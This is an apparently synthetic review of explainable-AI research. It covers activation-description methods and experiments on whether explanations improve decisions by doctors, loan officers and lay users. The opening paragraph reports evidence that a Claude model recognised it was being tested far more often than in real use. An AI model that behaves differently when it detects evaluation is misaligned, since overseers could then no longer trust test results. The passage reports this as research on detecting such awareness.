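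Good reconstruction is therefore evidence that a description contains information about an activation, but weak evidence that any particular sentence is true. Changing an activation and watching the output is a better test, though it can leave the interpretation open. For example, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activation only registered that a prompt looked artificial. They point out that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden beliefs and motives, where people most want an NLA's help.

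### Who can use these methods today

These methods require access to a model's activations, which the users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The woman asking about her two medicines would need the company to run an NLA for her. Anthropic used NLAs in safety checks before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It has also published its training code, NLAs for several open-weight models, and a public online demonstration.

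NLAs also take a lot of computation to run, because they write about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Someone would have to choose which parts to examine, and could miss the important step.

The example closest to a real user's problem is a medical one from Lindsey and colleagues. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and severe abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The attribution graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder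 or bile duct problem.

A doctor could use such an explanation because it names the suspected illness, which she can compare with the patient's symptoms. But the researchers chose a textbook case and warned that their tools don't make it safe to trust a model's medical answers without an expert. In another example, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

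None of these studies reports an experiment in which ordinary users, or experts such as doctors and loan officers, made decisions using explanations from inside a model. The investigators in Anthropic's auditing test and the readers in Denamganaï's experiments were AI agents. These results can't show whether a doctor would notice a false statement in an NLA's description, or trust the description more because it came from inside the model.

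## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

A heatmap on a chest scan is useful to a doctor if it leads her to act on more of the software's correct flags and dismiss more of the false ones. To test whether explanations do this, researchers give people cases with known answers, show some people the AI's output alone and others the output with an explanation, and compare their decisions. On average, adding an explanation improves decisions very little beyond the output alone, although some experiments with professionals have found clear benefits.

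### Appropriate reliance

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

Researchers have mostly asked people how much they trust a system instead of measuring how they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance directly, and argues that trust is a poor substitute. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A doctor may trust software because it usually agrees with her, and a bank employee may distrust a score but follow it because her manager expects her to. Satisfaction and a feeling of understanding are no better as measures, because the doctor could like a heatmap, feel that she understands why the software flagged a scan, and still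 order a needless biopsy.

Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough to show whether explanations improve their decisions either, because someone who accepts every output of an accurate system will usually be right without judging any of them.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's output and could then change it, which lets researchers see what the output did to the decision. Here is an invented example in which a doctor reads 100 chest scans:

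| Her first answer | The software's output | Scans | What she does next | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Keeps her answer on 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

On her own, the doctor would have gotten 75 scans right, and the software gets 80 right. Together they get 81 right.

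One way to score her is to count every scan. She ends up with the right answer on 72 of the 80 scans that the software got right, or 90%. She also corrects 9 of its 20 mistakes, so her error recovery, the share of wrong outputs that she replaces with the right answer, is 45%.

About half of the experiments used another pair of measures, which count only the scans where her first answer differed from the software's. Relative AI reliance is the share of her wrong answers that she corrects after seeing a right output, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she keeps after seeing a wrong output, here 9 out of 15, also 60%.

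The argument for these measures is that agreement reveals little about how the doctor uses the software. On 60 scans, she had already reached the right answer, so her agreement doesn't show whether she judged the software's output or would have accepted anything. But the measures leave out the five scans that she and the software both got wrong, and those patients are still misdiagnosed. A hospital should probably care more about error recovery, which includes those five scans.

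### How a higher score can hide more errors

Suppose the software is right about 80% of scans. Without explanations, doctors accept 95% of its right outputs and correct 20% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 98% of the right ones and correct only 10% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 scans, the results are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (out of 800) | 760 | 784 |
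| Wrong outputs corrected (out of 200) | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs let through | 160 | 180 |
| Correct decisions in total | 800 | 804 |

The explanations make the doctors more compliant, which raises accuracy from 80% to 80.4% because the software is usually right. But error recovery halves, and the doctors accept 20 more of the software's mistakes. Reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look like a small success.

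The general formula is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that users accept, and r is users' error recovery. When p is 80%, one extra point of acceptance raises accuracy as much as four extra points of error recovery. When p is 95%, it raises accuracy as much as 19 extra points. Average accuracy therefore becomes a worse guide to error recovery as AI systems improve.

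Whether the explanations help overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With them, the doctors reject 24 fewer correct outputs but accept 20 more wrong ones. The explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong output is more than 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that they selected for measuring appropriate reliance. Accuracy was still the most common measure. Sixteen experiments reported it, while 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Other studies of AI-assisted decisions, which weren't selected this way, probably report overreliance less often.

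### Explanations that persuade

The concern that explanations make people too compliant is several years old. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested people working with an AI's help on questions from the American law school admission test, beer reviews and book reviews.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists the experimental conditions. Some participants saw how confident the AI was. Others saw an explanation of its top answer, of its top two answers, or one that adapted to the case. Experts supplied the explanations for the law questions, and both experts and the AI supplied them for the reviews.

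Explaining two answers is a sensible precaution, because someone who reads only the case for the AI's choice gets no help arguing against it. Using experts' explanations also makes it harder to blame a bad result on a poor explanation algorithm. Schemmer and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can help convince people to follow incorrect suggestions.

They cite an experiment on type 1 diabetes by van der Waa and colleagues for the same point. Yet that experiment showed the largest improvement in accuracy in their own comparison of AI help with and without explanations. The two findings are compatible, because following an AI more readily makes people more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

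Matschak and colleagues (2026) looked for psychological causes of overreliance in a more recent experiment, *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*. They gave 200 people a price classification task with help from an AI, and showed some of them feature attributions. These explanations directly reduced how often consulting the AI led people astray. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, and both changes increased overreliance.

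The researchers controlled who saw an explanation but not how much anyone trusted the AI or held it responsible, so the second effect is a statistical inference. It fits the arithmetic of compliance and the earlier apartment-price experiments, in which people who could see a model's formula sometimes corrected its mistakes less.

### The average effect

The most useful estimate of the average effect comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). This meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. All the experiments used tasks with right and wrong answers.

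To compare results across tasks, Haag divided each difference in average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much participants' scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means five more correct decisions in every hundred.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
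| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the 0.52 gain seems to come from the AI's output, which people in that comparison received along with the explanation. Adding an explanation to the output has an effect of 0.09, or about one more correct decision in every hundred on the same assumption.

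Even this estimate may be too high, because the four experiments at high risk of bias reported the largest gains. "Risk of bias" refers to weaknesses that could distort a result, such as failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups or dropping more than a tenth of them from the analysis. Without these four experiments, the effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The criteria for low risk were not especially strict, because Haag included experiments whose only fault was the lack of a published research plan.

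The estimated effect of 0.05 is not statistically significant, but explanations may still do slight harm or bring a modest benefit, since the interval includes both. A large average benefit is unlikely, at least for the kinds of explanation and task that researchers have tested.

Haag found that no type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant on its own, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance, and the estimates for examples and counterfactuals were very imprecise. These results therefore don't give a bank good reason to choose SHAP over counterfactuals.

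Schemmer and colleagues had found a similar average four years earlier with far less data. In 11 comparisons with 999 observations, adding explanations to an AI's output had an average effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in another such study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Explanations could therefore help a great deal in one setting and do serious harm in another, even with an average effect close to zero.

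The two analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included statements of the AI's confidence, while Haag put systems that give such statements in the group without explanations. A doctor who learns that the software is 55% sure of a flag has good reason to look again, so this choice affects how much more an explanation can add.

Both analyses measured overall accuracy, so neither average can show whether users corrected more or fewer of the AI's errors. A gain of one correct decision in a hundred could come from better judgement or from users following the AI more often.

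### Whether people need to see the right answers

Improving on a person's unaided decisions is a weak test of an AI's help if the AI could do better alone. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of scans correctly, the software 85%, and the two together 80%. The software helps the doctor, but the hospital would make fewer mistakes by following the software every time.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this tougher standard in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They collected 74 studies and compared each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the teams did worse. The teams tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence reliably made the teams outperform the better of the two alone.

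Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants attended a single session, made about 30 decisions without practice, and got no outcome feedback, meaning they weren't told the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little basis for working out when the AI makes mistakes.

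They went back to the same 74 studies and separated those with and without such feedback. An effect above zero means that the team beat the better of the two alone:

| Conditions | Number of estimates | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, with or without explanations | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback, with or without explanations | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
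| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The loss is clear when people had explanations but no feedback. The gain when they had both is uncertain because its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 estimates. When people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve teamwork only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because if the loan officer sees that the model is usually wrong when its explanation mentions an old missed payment, she can learn to question those scores. In three studies with data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time when they had informative signals.

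But no study in the collection tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and not others. The comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and models. Researchers may, for example, give feedback more often on tasks that are easy to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for each of the study characteristics Vaccaro's team recorded, and the pattern remained. Unrecorded differences could still explain it, and they describe their evidence as "by no means definitive".

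The −0.31 compares a team with the better of the person and the AI, not with the same team without explanations, so it also doesn't measure the harm that explanations do. The explanations could have helped those teams even if they still performed worse than a very accurate AI.

Two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* found a benefit from explanations, although participants received no feedback during the task. In one, 149 German estate agents were asked to predict the listing prices of apartments, and in the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals were asked to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants either made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI, whose answer they did not see until the end.

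Before they began, some participants saw SHAP plots of how each input generally affected the AI's predictions, with three examples. Users don't normally receive this kind of explanation, called a global explanation. These participants became better at judging their own ability, delegated more often and chose more suitable cases to delegate. They benefited mainly when the plots showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

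A loan officer might discover in this way that the model gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, and start to doubt her own judgement of new customers. The result is encouraging because the participants were professionals and one task was close to a loan officer's job. However, they could not see the AI's predictions as they worked, so the experiments did not test whether they could catch wrong ones. The explanations taught them more about their own limits but did not improve their understanding of the AI.

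Many users could not get the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it will never find out whether Ana would have repaid, because it refused her. A radiologist may hear the result of a biopsy within weeks, but if she wrongly dismisses a flag, she may not find out unless the patient comes back ill. Employers could have staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, though few of those cases would involve people who had been refused.

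### Experiments with doctors

In one of the larger medical experiments, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on brain scans. Each participant reviewed the same 50 patients in three sessions, one without AI advice, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

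The annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. They did not make the participants faster. Participants, especially the less experienced ones, found the annotated advice more useful than the plain prediction.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises what appears to be the published version of this trial, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. When participants received correct advice with annotations, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For someone who would be right 80% of the time without AI, that would mean being right about 88% of the time.

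The 1.84 figure overstates the benefit of the annotations because it includes the benefit of the prediction itself and excludes every case in which the advice was wrong. A fair test would compare annotated predictions with predictions alone across all cases, and then separately for right and wrong advice.

Gaube and colleagues found that ignoring correct advice harmed diagnosis more than following incorrect advice. The advice's error rate may partly explain this. If 80% of the advice is right, participants have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. This result could change with less accurate software, or if doctors weighed a missed bleed more heavily than a false alarm.

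Another large set of experiments, reported in *Calibrating Reliance*, found that doctors tend to rely on AI too little. More than 300 medical professionals were tested on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart traces, and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and their appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Ignoring the AI was a more common problem than following its mistakes. The experiments did not test explanations, but they suggest that in some clinics useful explanations would persuade doctors to accept more correct outputs.

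By contrast, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. The AI was better than people at recognising subtle signs of disease, while people were better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant marks. Doctors who could tell these two kinds of image apart would know when to defer to the AI, but an explanation that only made the AI more convincing would not help them tell the difference.

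*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, describes an intensive-care experiment in a simulated hospital setting. Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while choosing doses of medication with suggestions from an AI, some of them deliberately unsafe. According to the summary *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*, the attention doctors gave to each of four kinds of explanation did not differ between safe and unsafe suggestions. If explanations help doctors catch dangerous advice, one might expect doctors to study them more closely when a suggestion looks wrong.

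The doctors responded differently to the unsafe suggestions, so they were not following the AI blindly. Still, Nagendran and Festor concluded that the explanations did not protect them from bad advice. They also found that the doctors did not reliably report how they had used the AI, which is another reason to be wary of questionnaires. With only 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

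Averages can hide differences between clinicians as well as between studies. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations made the sonographers more confident but did not increase their trust in the model or their reliance on it, and some did worse with explanations than without. Giving all of a hospital's staff the same explanations might therefore help some and hinder others, but a study of ten people is too small to show who would benefit.

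Some experiments could not have detected overreliance. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and included an annotation on the image. But anything that made them more likely to follow the advice would have improved their scores, including an explanation that would have persuaded them to accept a wrong diagnosis.

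### How far the results apply

Most of this evidence comes from short sessions. In an experiment with 30 decisions and an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, each participant sees only six mistakes. Correcting one more would raise the share she corrects by 17 percentage points, so researchers need many participants to measure that share well. Six mistakes are also too few for most people to learn where the AI goes wrong. A loan officer who uses the same model for a year might learn to read its explanations better or might stop reading them.

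The participants are often paid volunteers doing unfamiliar work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and in almost half the experiments, the task did not match their expertise. Such people may lack the knowledge to find a fault in an explanation, and they have little reason to spend time looking. Experts have more at stake in their own jobs, but a doctor in an experiment faces no interruptions, liability or risk that a patient will die.

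Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI. This lets researchers set how often it is wrong, but its mistakes may not resemble those of a real model. The error rate may also affect how carefully people check. A doctor who sees a wrong output in one case out of five has good reason to stay alert. If hospital software were wrong in one case out of fifty, she might lose the habit of checking, and a trial with a 20% error rate would then overstate the share of errors she would catch.

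Most of these experiments ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's output, because researchers need that answer to calculate relative reliance. The *Nature Medicine* study suggests that committing to an initial view may itself reduce overreliance. Ana's loan officer sees the 60% as soon as she opens the file, so she may be easier to sway than participants who answer first.

Many of the models in the pooled studies were weaker than those people use now. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and users may find those mistakes harder to recognise. Suppose the software reads 98% of scans correctly. A doctor who corrects all its mistakes but wrongly rejects 5% of its correct readings will be right on 95.1% of scans, so she would do better to accept every reading. Explanations could then improve her decisions only if they helped her find the rare mistakes without making her doubt many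 correct readings.

Haag's analysis covers feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, whereas language models explain their outputs in prose. Early results suggest that the form of that prose matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model explained its advice step by step. They also relied on the advice more appropriately in this format. When the model instead gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the findings, radiologists were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors use such lists routinely. These results may not carry over to chatbot users without medical training.

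## Explanations that let the user check the answer

Adding an explanation to an AI's output improves decisions very little on average, but that average includes many explanations that give users no way to test the answer. A checkable explanation makes it easier for the user to test whether the output is right. If a chatbot says that two medicines are safe together and quotes a line from the official leaflet, the user can look for that line in the leaflet. A user who gets a paragraph of pharmacology instead can only judge whether it sounds right.

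### A maze and a heatmap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In the paper's main example, the AI's answer is that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to trust this answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take an enormous amount of work but checking one is quick.

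If checking were perfect and effortless, even a poor AI would be useful. The user would accept its answer when it was right and work out her own when it was wrong:

team accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

If explanations let a user check each of the AI's answers, her accuracy with its help is p + (1 − p)h, where p is the share of cases the AI gets right and h is her own accuracy on the rest. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses from 1,000 possible labels to name the object in a picture, and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%, with its help. If its explanations were merely convincing, she would accept many of its wrong answers and be much less accurate than she is alone.

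A heatmap on a chest scan shows the doctor where to look, which may save her some time, but it doesn't let her check the diagnosis. It could look the same whether the shadow it highlights is a tumour or a harmless scar, and she still has to do the hard part, which is judging the shadow. A heatmap can sometimes expose a gross error, for example by highlighting a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps. A model can reach a wrong answer on grounds that look sensible, so the doctor sees nothing odd. It can also reach a right answer on bad grounds, and a doctor who notices may then reject a correct diagnosis, or at best has to read the scan from scratch.

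Whether a user can check an AI's answer depends on the question and not only on the type of explanation. Suppose an AI highlights text to support its answers. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might highlight praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible. The user would have to read the whole review to learn that it is negative. In Ana's case, the loan officer can look up the missed payment, but she can't check that it deserves a score of 30.

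Fok and Weld also think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. The drawn route lets the user check the answer even if the AI found the exit by some other method. They are right about a user who only has to accept or reject one answer, but an unfaithful explanation would not help a developer looking for a fault in the model, or an applicant who wants the real reason for a refusal.

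The evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, sorted by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the teams also beat both when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Fok and Weld found this pattern by sorting the experiments themselves after they had been published. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involved predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The type of task could therefore account for the difference in results just as well as the type of explanation. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they think most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

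### Whether people bother to check

Someone who can check an answer may still decide not to. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often overrely on AI by choice, after weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Suppose that a user who accepts a wrong answer loses an hour's work, and that a check would always catch the error. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves her 12 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than that. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only 72 seconds on average. As AI systems improve, explanations have to become quicker to check, or users will have good reason to stop checking. The user may also leave other people out of this calculation. A wrong refusal harms Ana the most, but the loan officer decides whether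 to spend ten minutes on her file.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. When the AI gave an explanation, the explanation showed the route to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

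| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted route or written directions | 340, of whom 170 were new | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| How obvious the AI's mistakes were | 286, of whom 31 were new | Overreliance fell to 0% when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
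| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up to see the route | 76 | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

The written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to match each word to a square. They relied on wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything a user needs to check the answer and still not help, because checking is too tedious.

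In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer if they also saw the route. They gave up about 17 more credits for the route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These results support the idea that people notice how much work an explanation saves them.

The 0% figure comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. A more serious limitation is that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a loan model that is wrong about an applicant produces a list of scores that looks like any other. The studies show that people use an easy check when they have one and the task is hard, but not that real AI systems can provide such checks.

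People's reports about using chatbots fit the account fairly well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on how much harm a mistake could do, and 11% said they did not check at all.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Mazes are an artificial task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help on two more demanding tasks. The participants were university students, who earned money for each correct answer.

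In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the students had to choose the panel that completed the pattern. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
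|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

All of the improvement in students' accuracy came from seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate. When the AI was wrong and a student had first disagreed with it, the student was right about 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation, so the explanation did not help students notice the AI's mistakes.

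The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student faced ten difficult puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a text, a heatmap or the probability it gave to each option. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

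The groups differed more in error recovery, which was 16.2% with the text explanations and 37.5% with the probabilities. But each group saw only 80 wrong answers in total, and the overall difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also received answers from different AI models, so the explanations were not the only difference between them.

The third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them:

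| What students saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the model's own explanations did far better than those given any other kind of help, and they were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. They also corrected more of the AI's wrong answers, so the explanations did not simply make them more compliant. Even so, they missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

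A plausible reason for the contrast between the two tasks is that explanations of logic questions are easier to check. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a student can compare each step of the argument with the passage. With a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the written account back into shapes, much like the written directions for the maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but point out that the experiments also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities. With groups of 20, the size of the benefit on logic questions is also uncertain. The experiment would be worth repeating with lawyers, or with questions on which the AI is right 95% of the time.

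### Tidier, more persuasive and more detailed explanations

If checking helps people, explanations with a clearer structure might help them too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, general knowledge and logic questions. The reasoning came in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its solution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers planted one mistake in some of the texts and asked participants to find it.

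| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Planted mistakes correctly located | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |

Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it was among the worst for finding mistakes, and they raised more false alarms with it than with any other format. A company that asked its customers which format they preferred would probably not end up choosing the one that best helped them check answers.

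The exact percentages deserve less weight. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so a difference of several percentage points may come from two or three people. The formats were also not tested in quite the same way, because only two of the six contained planted mistakes for the general-knowledge questions. And participants knew they were looking for errors, unlike most chatbot users, who want an answer.

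More persuasive explanations did not help people decide. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction for every case, and some also read an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

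None of the explanations clearly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral wording. Extremely persuasive explanations made people slower. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

This is what Fok and Weld would expect. A list of facts about a student's health, absences and study time doesn't show whether he will pass, and turning them into a story gives the user nothing more to check. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that explanations work once people get feedback, since these participants learned the right answer after every decision. However, each made only 20 decisions after a short practice, which may be too few to learn when an AI is unreliable.

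Breaking an answer into parts can also mislead people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications. Half of the participants also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

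| Separate verdicts | Right advice followed, verdicts hidden | Right advice followed, verdicts shown | Wrong advice rejected, verdicts hidden | Wrong advice rejected, verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that the two verdicts agreed, they followed the overall advice more, even when it was wrong. When they saw a disagreement, they behaved as if they had not seen it. Both verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

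Participants had reason to find agreement reassuring, because in many real systems it probably is associated with accuracy. The researchers had removed that link here, and participants got no feedback that could have revealed this. But the experiment shows that people can mistake extra detail about how an AI works for extra evidence about the car. Written explanations, which half of the participants saw, raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mainly because people followed more of the right advice. Even the group that received both kinds of detail was right only 66.9% of the time and would have done better by always following the AI.

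### Links to sources

A link to a source looks like the ideal checkable explanation for a chatbot's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 people, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. For each question, they saw the AI's answer alone or with an explanation, with three links, or with both:

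| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links helped people with both right and wrong answers, and raised error recovery by 10 percentage points. But most of that gain disappeared when people also had an explanation. This is discouraging because chatbots normally provide links and explanations together.

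Participants had links for four of the eight questions, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Some of this gap may exist because careful people click more. Even those who opened a link were wrong 63% of the time in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

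The pattern is similar with commercial chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on every platform. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Users were still satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

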